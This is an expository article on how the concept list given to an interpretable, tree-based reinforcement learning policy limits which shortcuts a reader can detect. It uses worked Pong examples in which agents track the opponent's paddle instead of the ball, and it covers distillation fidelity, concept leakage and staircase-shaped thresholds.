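# How the choice of concepts limits the shortcuts an interpretable game-playing policy can reveal

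## Policies that act through a fixed list of named concepts

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes. In most current game-playing agents the policy is a neural network, and nobody can tell from its many parameters why the agent moved left rather than right. Some researchers therefore build agents that choose every action using only a short list of named features, such as the positions of objects on the screen, so that a person can read which features the policy uses. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) reports that such a policy for the Atari game Pong relied on the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. But reading a policy this way can reveal only its use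 of features that the designers listed, which makes it hard to know what to conclude about a cue they left off.

A smaller game can illustrate these terms. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes a toy version of Pong with one ball and one paddle, which slides along the bottom of the screen. The ball bounces off the top, the sides and the paddle, and the game ends when the ball reaches the bottom and misses the paddle. Five numbers give the whole state: the ball's horizontal and vertical positions, its horizontal and vertical velocities, and the paddle's position. The actions are left, right and stay. The example here adds a small lamp, absent from the original game, in the corner of the screen. The lamp glows whenever the paddle will have to move left to meet the ball and is dark otherwise.

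An agent could do well at this game by following the lamp. The lamp would then be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not what the task is about. An agent relying on it would fail when the lamp stopped predicting the right action, for instance when the bulb burned out. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, deliberately produced a shortcut by training a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, and the network learned the positions instead of the shapes. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance once the objects moved. Testing it only on pictures like the training pictures could not have revealed which rule it had learned,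 just as ten thousand games with a working lamp could not reveal whether an agent tracks the ball or the lamp. Game agents do learn shortcuts. When Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, gave trained agents easier versions of their own Atari games, such as a road-crossing game in which all the cars stand still, every type of agent scored markedly worse overall.

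### Trees, bottlenecks and objects

To find a shortcut by reading a policy, a person needs the policy in a readable form, usually a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, with an action at the end of every branch. A tree for toy Pong might first test whether the ball is more than four units to the left of the paddle's centre and, if so, move the paddle left. If not, it would test whether the ball is more than four units to the right and, if so, move the paddle right. Otherwise the paddle would stay where it is.

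Good trees are hard to train directly by reinforcement learning, so researchers often use distillation, in which they train a network, the teacher, and then train a simpler policy to imitate its actions. In each round of Bastani and colleagues' method, VIPER, the current tree plays the game and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each state the tree reached. VIPER then fits a new tree to all the examples so far, giving more weight to states in which a wrong move does more harm. The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and played toy Pong as well as the network did.

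A tree that tests single pixels would be little easier to read than the network, so the tests have to use concepts, which are named features that a person can understand, such as the horizontal distance between ball and paddle. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) sets out the general design for image classifiers. In a concept bottleneck, one part of the model, the concept detector, turns a knee X-ray into values for listed concepts such as "bone spurs", and another part computes the severity of the arthritis from those values alone. The concepts are hard if the detector passes each one on as a yes or no, and soft if it passes on a score or probability. A person can also make an intervention, which means replacing a computed concept value with another, often the true one, to see how the decision changes. Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention changes the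 value inside the model and doesn't show whether the concept causes the outcome in reality.

In games, the concepts usually come from objects. An object-centric policy receives a list of objects and their properties instead of pixels, and its concept detector is an object extractor. SCoBots, the agents of Delfosse and colleagues, start from each object's class, present and previous coordinates, height, width, main colour and orientation. Fixed functions then compute further concepts from these properties, including relational concepts, such as distance, that involve two or more objects. An action selector receives only the result. A policy's concept vocabulary is the full list of concepts it may use, together with the functions that combine them.

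People write the list of concepts, and their definitions determine much of what it can include. The objects for SCoBots came from software introduced in *OCAtari* (2023), which counts something as an object only if it is small and the agent can interact with it. This rule excludes the walls in Pong, which an agent can learn to allow for anyway, and the maze in MsPacman, which is a more serious loss. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) reports that practitioners usually pick a first set of concepts by hand, train a policy on it, check the score and revise the set. They stop when the score is good, whether or not the set would let anyone notice a shortcut.

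### Equal concept values, equal actions

Let s be the state, g the function that computes the concept values, f the function that picks an action from them, and a the action. The policy is then

a = f(g(s)).

If two states s and s′ have the same concept values, then g(s) = g(s′), and so f(g(s)) = f(g(s′)). The policy must therefore take the same action in both states or, if it chooses at random, choose with the same probabilities.

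Suppose a policy for toy Pong uses only two concepts: the ball's horizontal position minus the paddle's, and whether the ball is falling. The policy must treat a falling ball at 10 with the paddle at 16 the same as a falling ball at 4 with the paddle at 10, because the difference is −6 in both cases. It must also treat screens with a glowing lamp and a dark lamp alike if the ball and paddle are the same, and training cannot change this. Geirhos and colleagues note a similar exclusion in their own example, where a convolutional network's design would have ruled out the location shortcut because the network applies the same filters all over the image.

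The contrapositive gives a useful test. If switching only the lamp changes the action, the switch must have changed at least one concept value.

The list of concepts that excludes the lamp also excludes useful information. Neither of the two concepts includes the ball's horizontal velocity, so the policy cannot distinguish a ball that will land on the left from one that is about to bounce off the left wall and come back. Raman and colleagues treat a list of concepts as a way of merging states, which is harmless only where the merged states require the same action. A designer who shortens the list for readability therefore also decides which situations the policy cannot tell apart.

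All this holds only for a strict bottleneck, one with no other route from the input to the action. Koh and colleagues point out that a model that takes the raw input alongside the concepts has a side channel, so nobody can intervene on a concept in isolation. Some game agents have such a channel by design. Delfosse and colleagues mention an earlier multi-agent system with an optional layer that passes additional, unnamed information to the action selector, and they leave that layer out of SCoBots to keep the policy understandable. If f remembers earlier steps, the argument applies to whole histories of concept values, provided f keeps no record of anything else.

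If the bottleneck is strict and f is a tree, the tree is a complete account of how the policy uses the values of g. It contains every test that can affect the action, and every test in it uses a listed concept. A tree with several hundred nodes can take a long time to read, but it is still complete. If f is a neural network, the bottleneck is just as strict, but the account is no longer readable. Delfosse and colleagues therefore train a small network as the action selector and then distil it into a tree.

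The account doesn't show how g computed its values. A learned detector for "the ball is left of the paddle" might work by checking the lamp. It would be right nearly every time in training, and the tree built on it would look like a sensible ball-tracker. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a detector that relies on spurious correlations can still score high on concept accuracy if the validation data contain the same correlations. How much this matters depends on where g comes from. Delfosse and colleagues mostly took their objects from the game's working memory, using OCAtari, so their g had no learned part that could rely on the lamp, but an agent that has to find its concepts in pixels lacks this protection.

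### The policy and its teacher

A distilled tree can play the game itself or stand in for the network that plays it, and the two uses support different claims. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, separates policies that are understandable in themselves from surrogate models, which are readable substitutes for an opaque policy. He counts 54 works of the first kind and 34 of the second, with decision trees in both groups. If the tree plays the game, a correct reading of the tree is a correct reading of the player, but if the network plays, the reader must also assume that the network acts on the same features, which a = f(g(s)) does not establish. Bastani and colleagues found a counterexample in toy Pong, lengthened the paddle slightly to remove it, and then proved that their tree never loses. That proof covers only the tree, so it would remain valid even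 if the network that taught the tree had been following a lamp.

What does a tree learn from a teacher that had access to more? Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, give an exact answer for an ideal student, one that may take any form and trains perfectly. In each situation it learns the average of what the teacher does across all the states that look the same to the student. With z for a particular set of concept values and S for a state drawn from the training data, this reads

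π_student(z) = E[π_teacher(S) | g(S) = z],

where π denotes a policy's action probabilities and E an average.

Suppose the teacher works from pixels and follows only the lamp, while the student has the two concepts from before. Before each serve, the ball rests above the middle of the paddle and the lamp already glows if the ball will go left, so all serves look identical to the student. If half of them go left, the student learns to move left with probability 0.5, which is useless for playing and shows no trace of the lamp. Once the ball is falling, the lamp mostly agrees with the ball's side, except when a bounce is coming. If they agree 98% of the time, the student moves left with probability 0.98 when the ball is on the left, and a tree that always takes the likelier action simply moves left. Someone reading the tree would see a policy that tracks the ball, and the tree would keep playing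 if the lamp broke, even though its teacher would fail.

Disagreement between tree and teacher is therefore worth measuring. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) show in *RAIL* that the imitation error cannot reach zero if the teacher acts differently in states that the student cannot tell apart and such states occur. The tree's game score cannot replace this measurement. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats the two separately and calls the degree of match between a distilled policy and its teacher fidelity. Low fidelity can be a sign that the concepts leave out something the teacher uses, but a tree that is too small will also disagree with its teacher. High fidelity does not show that the tree and its teacher use the same features. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*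 that a model can imitate another almost perfectly and still "use completely different features", as the tree that matches the lamp-follower 98 times in 100 does. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023) accordingly claims only that the path through a surrogate tree gives rules with which the agent *may* have reasoned.

Changing how the teacher is trained can narrow the gap. Mammadov and colleagues train the teacher on a representation that keeps only information the student can recover from its own observations. In SCoBots, the network and the tree receive the same concept values, so the network cannot have used a cue that those values do not carry. A teacher trained on pixels could have used such a cue.

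### Four ways to miss a shortcut

A person who reads a concept-based policy and finds nothing suspicious may have missed a shortcut in any of four ways. Some of these lead the reader to a false belief about the teacher, and others to a false belief about the concept-based policy itself.

A teacher network may use a cue that the policy distilled from it cannot express. For example, the network might move left before a serve because a lamp glows. If the distilled decision tree has no concept for the lamp, it makes the same move at every serve, whether or not the lamp is glowing. Reading the tree still shows correctly how the tree plays, but the teacher's reliance on the lamp appears only as lower fidelity, meaning the tree matches the teacher's moves less often.

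**The dependence appears under the name of a correlated concept.** The network follows the lamp during play, but the tree that imitates it tests whether the ball is left of the paddle. Fidelity is high here, so it doesn't reveal the mistake. The opposite mistake is also possible, where the imitation shows an objectionable dependence that the teacher lacks. Rudin describes how journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the outputs of COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Their model depended on race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

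**Another concept's value carries the cue.** Suppose a learned detector gives "the ball is falling" a score of 0.99 when the lamp glows and 0.90 when it is dark, and the tree tests whether the score is above 0.95. The result depends on the lamp, although the test names only the ball. This is concept leakage, in which a concept's computed value carries information that its true value does not contain. The reader is now wrong about the interpretable policy itself, with no teacher involved. The equation a = f(g(s)) still holds because the two lamp states no longer have equal concept values. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the training objective, which rewards a component for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for encoding anything else. According to the paper, a single component could,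 in the worst case, encode the entire input.

Turning the score into a hard yes or no would remove the information about the lamp in this example, because 0.99 and 0.90 both become yes. Not every leak is a shortcut, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) objects to equating the two because neural networks learn shortcuts with or without concepts. That is a fair point about where shortcuts come from, but the leak still matters to someone reading a tree, because it labels the cue with the wrong name.

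**The cue is spread over several listed features.** The lamp's glow tints the paddle, and the list contains the paddle's red, green and blue values. The tree tests red near the top and blue five tests further down, and the two results together track the lamp. The list is complete and correctly labelled, and the account of f is complete, but no single test appears to be about a lamp.

Decision trees are prone to obscuring a dependence on an unlisted concept because each test in a tree usually concerns one value. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relational concepts from their agents, the neural action selectors did noticeably worse in one of nine games and the trees in six. A network can compute the distance between two objects from their coordinates, but a tree has to approximate it with many tests of single coordinates. If distance isn't a listed concept, the tree's dependence on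 it is spread across those tests, where a reader who already suspects it can find it.

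## Atari Pong described with and without the opponent's paddle

Atari Pong has two paddles, while the toy version has one. The agent controls the right paddle, and a simple program inside the game controls the left. A side scores when the ball gets past the other side's paddle, and the game ends when either side has 21 points. The agent's score is its points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21. Bastani and colleagues distilled a policy for this game into a decision tree whose inputs did not include the opponent's paddle. Six years later, Delfosse and colleagues used the same distillation method with a list of concepts that did include it. Both trees played well, but only the second gave reason to suspect a shortcut.

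### The 2018 tree and its inputs

The teacher in the 2018 experiment was a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes the screen's pixels as input and estimates a value Q(s, a) for every action a in the current state s. This value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and then follows its usual policy. The network picks the action with the highest value. It averaged 21.0 over 50 games, which is the maximum score, so it never conceded a point.

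Instead of pixels, the student received the ball's horizontal and vertical position, the ball's velocity in both directions, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the agent's own paddle. None of these inputs describes the opponent's paddle. Bastani and colleagues call this a seven-dimensional description, although they name eight quantities.

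VIPER ran for 80 rounds of ten games each, with the teacher playing in the first round and the newest tree in all the others. The tree has to play because its small mistakes lead to positions that the teacher never reaches, and it needs examples of how to recover from them. In each round, VIPER drew a training sample from all the examples so far. The chance of drawing a state was proportional to

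w(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a),

which is the gap between the best and the worst available action. Suppose the ball is flying away from the agent, and the actions up, down and stay have values of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89. The weight is only 0.01, because the agent has plenty of time to correct a wrong move. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and only moving up will stop it, the values might be 0.9, −0.8 and −0.7, which gives a weight of 1.7. VIPER would then draw the second state 170 times as often as the first.

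A standard tree-growing algorithm fitted a tree to each sample. At each node, it compared one number with one threshold, choosing the number and threshold that best separated the teacher's actions. VIPER kept the best of the 80 trees. That tree had 769 nodes and also averaged 21.0.

The reason for the weights lies in a short result that Bastani and colleagues prove. Let V(s) be the teacher's expected reward from state s onwards, and let π be the tree. Then

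teacher's expected score − tree's expected score = the expected sum, over the states the tree visits, of V(s) − Q(s, π(s)).

Each term is the reward lost when the tree makes its own move instead of the teacher's. VIPER is designed to keep this sum small and so preserve the teacher's score. The procedure does not favour a tree that uses the same cues as the teacher over one that uses different cues to choose equally good moves.

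Weighting also seemed to make the trees much smaller. Without it, the same procedure needed 3,459 nodes instead of 127 to reach a score of 20, and 7,967 nodes to reach 21. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found no such advantage on the original Atari game. Their trees could also test the difference between two features, which may explain the disagreement. They add that the 2018 result came from Bastani and colleagues' own implementation of Pong, although the 2018 paper refers to the Atari environment. If they are right, the opponent in that implementation may have moved differently from the Atari one.

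Bastani and colleagues also measured how far the tree's inputs could change without changing its action. A policy is ε-robust at a state s₀ if it takes the same action in every state whose inputs each differ from those of s₀ by at most ε. The largest such ε, the tolerance, is easy to compute for a tree. Each test on the way to a leaf sets an upper or lower limit on one input, so the states that reach that leaf form a box. A linear program finds the distance from s₀ to each box with a different action, and the smallest of these distances is the tolerance. At five randomly chosen states, the tolerance ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each computation took less than 2.9 seconds. Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same states, using a network with the same inputs as the tree, and failed to finish the fifth within an hour.

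This check covers only changes to the listed inputs, so it could not have detected a dependence on the opponent. The tree had no such dependence, because VIPER could not have produced a tree of any size that used an unlisted object. If someone paused the game and moved the opponent's paddle from the top of the screen to the bottom, the tree would choose the same action throughout, but the teacher might change its action because it received the whole screen.

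The motion of the agent's own paddle could have added a little indirect information about the opponent to the training data. In the first round, the teacher moved that paddle, so its acceleration and jerk reflected whatever the teacher had just responded to. But that round supplied only ten of the 800 games. In the rest, a tree moved the paddle using only the listed quantities.

### The opponent on the list

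SCoBots, the agents of Delfosse and colleagues, choose an action in three stages. For Pong, the object extractor lists the ball, the two paddles and the two score displays. A relation extractor then applies the fixed functions to these objects. For a pair of objects, the functions compute the horizontal, vertical and straight-line distances between them, their midpoint, and where one lies relative to the other's path. For a single object, they compute its speed, its velocity and the name of its colour. The action selector uses the results to choose a move. Delfosse and colleagues first trained the selector as a network with two layers of 64 units, on 20 million frames of play, and then distilled it with VIPER.

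The general-purpose functions ran over the objects in the game, so this list contained the vertical distances from the agent's paddle to the ball and to the opponent's paddle, without anyone having to suspect that the opponent mattered.

The decision tree used both the ball and the opponent's paddle. A poster by Delfosse and colleagues shows the six tests behind one upward move. Four concern the vertical distance between the ball and the agent's paddle, and one concerns the height of the agent's paddle. The last checks whether the vertical distance between the two paddles is greater than 8, and the poster gives this distance as the reason for the move. The paper concludes that the agent is largely ignoring the ball. However, most of the tests on this path involve the ball, and counting tests does not show how often each one decides the move. The tree gave good reason to suspect that the agent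 was relying on the opponent's paddle, but confirming this shortcut took further work.

The researchers first looked at how the opponent moves. As Blüml and colleagues describe it, the game's program moves the opponent's paddle down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it. To measure how closely the two heights agree, Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent every ten frames, which gives about 10,000 pairs of numbers. They computed three correlation coefficients:

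- Pearson's coefficient, which measures how close the pairs come to lying on a straight line, was 99.6%.
- Spearman's coefficient, which does the same for the ranks of the heights, was 99.5%.
- Kendall's coefficient was 96.4%. It compares every recorded moment with every other one. Leaving ties aside, this value means that in about 98% of comparisons, the moment with the higher ball was also the moment with the higher opponent.

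These figures describe random play, in which the agent loses nearly every point. A strong agent wins points by sending the ball where the opponent cannot reach it in time, and the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle then differ. But at those moments the ball is travelling away from the agent, so the position of the agent's paddle hardly matters. The shortcut still works when the agent needs it, as the ball approaches, because the opponent is still following the ball and its paddle remains a good guide to the ball's height.

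It is less clear why a policy would rely on the opponent's height rather than the ball's when it has both. Delfosse and colleagues point out that the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable signal. This is plausible for an agent that learns from pixels, but less convincing for SCoBots. Their object positions came from the game's memory, which can still hold a position for the ball when it briefly disappears from the screen.

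An earlier experiment supports the explanation for pixel agents. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes a version of Pong that Neuwirth and Riley built for an interactive exhibit. Agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball often reached 21 points after about 6,000 rounds of training. The same agents did no better than random moves against a human or an opponent that tracked the ball only while it was approaching. Neuwirth and Riley suggested that the agents were using the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position. They guessed that a more visible ball might serve the same purpose, so they enlarged it from 2 pixels across to 6. The resulting agent outperformed their other agents and played well enough to compete with people.

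Delfosse and colleagues call the Pong shortcut "previously unknown", which overlooks this earlier hint. Neuwirth and Riley had no readable policy and noticed the problem because they wanted visitors to play against the agent. Delfosse and colleagues found it in the tests of a decision tree, then designed experiments to check that suspicion.

### Hiding the opponent and stopping it

Scores on the normal game did not reveal a problem. SCoBots averaged 17.2 with the full list of concepts and 17.5 with a pruned list that left out the opponent. A network that learned from pixels averaged 16.4, and a random agent scored −20.7. The differences among the three trained agents are smaller than the spread between runs, which was 1.5 to 1.9 points, so they are weak evidence that any one of them played better.

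An importance map shows which parts of the screen most affect a network's choice of action, but not how the network uses them. For pixel networks that played Pong, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. This had also looked reassuring, because a sensible player watches the ball to meet it and the opponent to aim away from it. But a network that estimated the ball's height from the opponent's paddle could produce much the same map.

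An earlier map of a Pong agent was less reassuring. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) reports that, as the ball approached, one strong agent attended to very little except its own paddle, "not even the ball". The paper concludes that the agent had overfitted to its particular opponent, because the game was so predictable that the agent hardly needed to watch it. The map did not raise the suspicion that the agent was using the opponent's paddle as a proxy for the ball.

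Delfosse and colleagues therefore made the opponent invisible while leaving it in play. Both the pixel network and the SCoBots that had learned with the opponent in view fell to about the level of random play. The SCoBots that had learned without the opponent in view could still play.

This result is striking but hard to interpret, because hiding an object can make a policy fail for more than one reason. A pixel network that was never trained on screens with only one paddle might fail because the picture is unfamiliar, regardless of how it used the opponent. A policy with listed concepts has a similar problem, because the software still has to supply values for the opponent's coordinates. If it supplies zeros, for example, the calculated distance between the paddles no longer describes the game, and even a tree that used the opponent only for aiming could play badly.

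A better test keeps every object visible and changes how the opponent moves. In a variant called LazyEnemy, the opponent stands still after returning the ball and starts moving again once the agent has hit it back. The opponent's paddle stays within the positions it takes in normal play. The only change is that its height stops following the ball's while the agent is trying to meet the ball. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) describes how the variant was built without access to the game's source code. Two cells of the game's memory hold the opponent's position. The game overwrites one of them at every step, so the researchers had to change the other. Their program compares the ball's current and previous positions, and if the ball is heading for the agent, it keeps resetting the opponent to where it was when it hit the ball.

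In the experiments, agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, scored 16.0 on normal Pong but −12.6 on LazyEnemy. PPO agents trained on LazyEnemy reached 18.1, so the variant was not too hard to learn. Human players scored −13.7 on the normal game and −12.2 on the variant. There were few of them and their scores varied a lot, but they showed no sign of the agents' sharp drop.

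Blüml and colleagues later ran the same test on six kinds of agent that play from pixels. One was the deep Q-network (DQN), the same type as the 2018 teacher, and three were modified versions of it (MDQN, i-DQN and C51). The other two, PPO and IMPALA, learn in other ways, and IMPALA also used a more complex network than the rest. None of the agents had trained on the variant.

| Agent | Normal Pong | LazyEnemy |
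|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Scores collapsed for five of the six agents, but IMPALA lost only three points, so learning Pong from pixels does not always make an agent rely heavily on the opponent. IMPALA was also weaker than most of the others on the normal game, and the experiment does not separate the effects of its network and its training method.

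*Does DQN really learn?* (2022) offers another possible explanation for the agents' collapse. It describes deep Q-networks that perfect a "kill shot" towards the top or bottom of the screen, which the built-in opponent cannot return. On this account, a change in the opponent hurts the agent because the shot no longer works. That would explain why the agent wins fewer points, but not why it loses so many. If the kill shot had merely stopped working, the rallies would have become longer. But a typical score of −15 means the agent lost 21 to 6, and it concedes a point only when its own paddle misses the ball.

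An agent that had memorised whole rallies would also miss balls if the opponent's play changed, because the rallies would be unfamiliar. Blüml and colleagues' setup makes such memorisation less likely. At each step, there is a 0.25 probability that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the one it has just chosen, so a memorised sequence of moves soon goes wrong.

Still more direct evidence comes from one Pong policy, which Kohler and colleagues distilled into a short program with six tests, one of which used the opponent's height. They replaced that height with the ball's, without retraining. The edited program played the normal game as well as before, and its score no longer dropped on LazyEnemy. If the program had needed the opponent's position for aiming, this change should have damaged its normal play. The result fits a program that had used the opponent's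 height as a substitute for the ball's. It also shows that one test out of six can be enough to make a policy fail.

### A worked example of a shortcut lost in distillation

Delfosse and colleagues' Pong tree could reveal the shortcut because its list of concepts included the opponent. A small example shows what happens when the teacher relies on the opponent but the student's list contains only the ball and the agent's own paddle.

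Measure heights in pixels from the top of the screen, so that larger numbers are lower down. The teacher ignores the ball. It moves up if the opponent's paddle is more than 4 pixels above its own, moves down if the opponent's paddle is more than 4 pixels below, and otherwise stays. The opponent follows the ball and is never more than 3 pixels away from it. The student has one concept, the ball's height minus the height of its own paddle. The training data contain six moments:

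| Ball | Opponent | Own paddle | Opponent minus own | Teacher's action | Ball minus own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 62 | 100 | −38 | up | −40 |
| 96 | 97 | 103 | −6 | up | −7 |
| 110 | 109 | 112 | −3 | stay | −2 |
| 121 | 120 | 118 | 2 | stay | 3 |
| 140 | 138 | 132 | 6 | down | 8 |
| 160 | 157 | 130 | 27 | down | 30 |

The student receives only the last two columns. A standard tree-growing algorithm puts its thresholds halfway between neighbouring examples with different actions, here at −4.5 and 5.5. The resulting tree moves up if the ball is more than 4.5 pixels above the paddle, moves down if the ball is more than 5.5 pixels below it, and otherwise stays. It agrees with the teacher in all six cases. Anyone who reads it will see a policy that follows the ball, which is a correct description of the tree.

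Now suppose the opponent stops at a height of 60 while the ball heads for a height of 150, and the agent's paddle is at 100. The teacher compares 60 with 100 and moves its paddle up, away from the ball. The paddle stops at about 64 and, because it is only 16 pixels tall, misses the ball by a wide margin. The tree compares 150 with 100 and moves its paddle down, towards the ball.

Would the normal game have shown any difference between the two? Let e be the opponent's height minus the ball's height, which always lies between −3 and 3. Then

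opponent − own = (ball − own) + e.

If the ball is more than 7 pixels below the paddle's centre, the opponent must be more than 4 pixels below it, so the teacher and the tree both move down. By the same reasoning, both move up if the ball is more than 7 pixels above the centre. If the ball is within 1 pixel of the centre, both stay. They can disagree only when the ball is between 1 and 7 pixels above or below the centre. The paddle extends 8 pixels in each direction, so the ball is then level with part of the paddle, and a single different move will seldom lose a point.

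This makes the shortcut hard to notice through low fidelity. The tree and the teacher disagree only when the paddle is already nearly level with the ball. VIPER tends to give these states little weight because the choice of action there makes little difference to the score. That weighting is right for producing a tree that plays well, but in this example the disagreements are the only evidence in normal play that the teacher is not using the ball's position.

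Even if the opponent had been on the list, the algorithm could have chosen either "opponent minus own" or "ball minus own", because both separate the teacher's actions perfectly in these six examples. With more data, small disagreements between the two would favour the opponent, whose height reproduces the teacher's rule exactly. A reader who finds only the ball in a tree therefore needs to know whether the opponent was on the list and whether the data contained enough cases in which the two implied different actions.

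The real 2018 tree was harder to read than this one because its list did not include the height difference between the ball and the paddle. The tree could still omit a teacher's reliance on the opponent in the same way.

### What follows for the 2018 teacher and its tree

Nobody is known to have tested Bastani and colleagues' teacher with an opponent that is hidden or stands still, so the claim that it relied on the opponent is an inference from later tests on similar agents. Blüml and colleagues' deep Q-network fell from 19 to −15 on LazyEnemy, and Delfosse and colleagues saw similar drops in several deep Q-networks when they hid the opponent. These results give the inference some support, but the example of IMPALA and doubt about which implementation of Pong the 2018 experiment used weaken it. Networks of the same type can also learn different policies if their training differs. It seems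 more likely than not that the 2018 teacher used the shortcut, but its tree provides no evidence either way.

The matching scores don't show whether the teacher followed the ball or the opponent's paddle, since the tree could have scored 21.0 either way. Bastani and colleagues do not report how often the tree and the teacher chose the same action, and the worked example suggests that this rate could also have been high in both cases.

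Running the missing test on a new network of the same type would now take little computing time. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games in *JAXtari* so that researchers can change the rules directly in the code, without having to find the right memory cells. With their software, a PPO agent can train from pixels for 100 million steps in less than an hour on one graphics processor. They recommend training agents only on the normal games and then scoring them on modified versions. Such a test would show how easily networks of this type pick up the shortcut, but not what the 2018 network had learned.

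The 2018 tree is still an accurate description of its own policy. Bastani and colleagues wanted a policy whose properties they could verify, and they presented the tree as a controller, not as an explanation of how the teacher chose its moves.

The 2018 tree also did not need the opponent's paddle as an input to win the normal game, averaging 21.0 without it. The SCoBots that learned without the paddle averaged 17.5, and Delfosse and colleagues explain that an agent can win by returning steep shots that the opponent struggles to catch. Leaving the paddle out therefore did not lower the tree's score on the normal game, and it guaranteed that the tree could not follow the paddle.

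Delfosse and colleagues made a similar omission, but only after they had found the shortcut. They also trained a new network on the shortened list, so the teacher lost access to the opponent's position too. In another experiment, they left the shortcut available but gave the agent an extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball. They report that this agent did not rely on the opponent either.

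A policy can still depend on the opponent after the opponent's position is removed from its concepts. A tree that uses only the ball and its own paddle can learn to hit the ball at an angle where this opponent cannot reach it. The opponent's weakness then affects the tree's thresholds, even though every test concerns the ball or the agent's paddle. Against a better opponent, such a tree might keep returning the ball but score much less often.

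## Object-centric Atari agents and shortcuts made of several features

The SCoBots tree for Pong could test the vertical distance between the two paddles because that distance was on the list of concepts. If the list had contained only each paddle's vertical position, the tree could still have depended on the distance without it appearing in any line.

### A staircase of thresholds

Let P and E be the distances, in pixels, from the top of the screen to the agent's paddle and the opponent's paddle. Suppose a teacher moves up when P − E is positive, meaning its paddle is lower than the opponent's, and down when P − E is negative. A tree can copy this rule exactly with one test if P − E is on the list. Otherwise, every test has to compare either P or E with a fixed number.

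On a square plot with E along the bottom and P up the side, the teacher's rule divides the square along the diagonal where P = E. A test on P makes a horizontal cut and a test on E makes a vertical one, so the tree can follow the diagonal only in steps.

Delfosse and colleagues give the paddle's vertical range in Pong as 34 to 190, which is 156 pixels. Assume that the opponent has the same range, and that the tree should agree with the teacher whenever the two heights differ by more than 6 pixels. The tree can divide the opponent's range into 13 strips, each 12 pixels wide, and compare the agent's paddle with the middle of the strip that the opponent is in. Three of the 13 steps look like this:

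| Opponent's height | Move up if the agent's paddle is lower on the screen than |
|---|---|
| 82 to 94 | 88 |
| 94 to 106 | 100 |
| 106 to 118 | 112 |

Finding the right strip takes 12 tests on E, and the 13 strips need one test on P each, which makes 25 tests. In general, for a range of L pixels and a tolerance of w pixels, the strips are 2w wide and

number of tests = L/w − 1,

if the strips fit the range exactly. A tolerance of 3 pixels takes 51 tests, and a tolerance of 1 pixel takes 155.

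No arrangement of single-variable tests needs fewer than 25. Take two states in which the agent's paddle is just over w pixels lower than the opponent's, so that the tree must move up. If the opponent's heights in these states are clearly more than 2w apart, the two states cannot share a leaf, which is the end of a branch. Each leaf covers a rectangle of the square, so a leaf containing both states would also contain one in which the agent's paddle is more than w pixels higher than the opponent's, where the tree must move down. The tree in the example therefore needs at least 13 leaves for moving up and, by the same reasoning, 13 for moving down, and a tree with 26 leaves has 25 tests.

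This count covers every combination of heights, but a tree trained on real games could use fewer tests by skipping combinations that rarely occur. A cue that combined three features would need far more tests, because the boundary would be a surface instead of a line and the number of leaves would grow roughly with the square of L/w.

When the opponent is at 100 and the agent's paddle is at 130, the tree moves up because the opponent's height is above 94 but not above 106, and the paddle's height is above 100. Each of these tests concerns one object and would look reasonable in a policy that tracks the ball, since a player has to know where its own paddle is and can use the opponent's position to aim. The dependence on P − E appears only across branches, where the paddle threshold rises from 88 to 100 to 112 from one strip of opponent heights to the next. The path to a single action doesn't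 show this pattern. A reader who already suspected it could plot the thresholds and find them along a diagonal, although in a learned tree they would be uneven and mixed with tests on the ball.

### Large trees and small trees

A staircase needs a large tree, and people struggle to read large trees. Kohler and colleagues call VIPER's trees explainable because anyone can list the tests that led to a given action. But they do not count deep trees as interpretable, because a person could not carry out the computation unaided. This distinction matters especially for composite shortcuts, which become visible only when the reader compares many paths. Listing the tests behind one action works equally well in a tree with 20 nodes and one with 769, but it does not reveal a composite shortcut in either.

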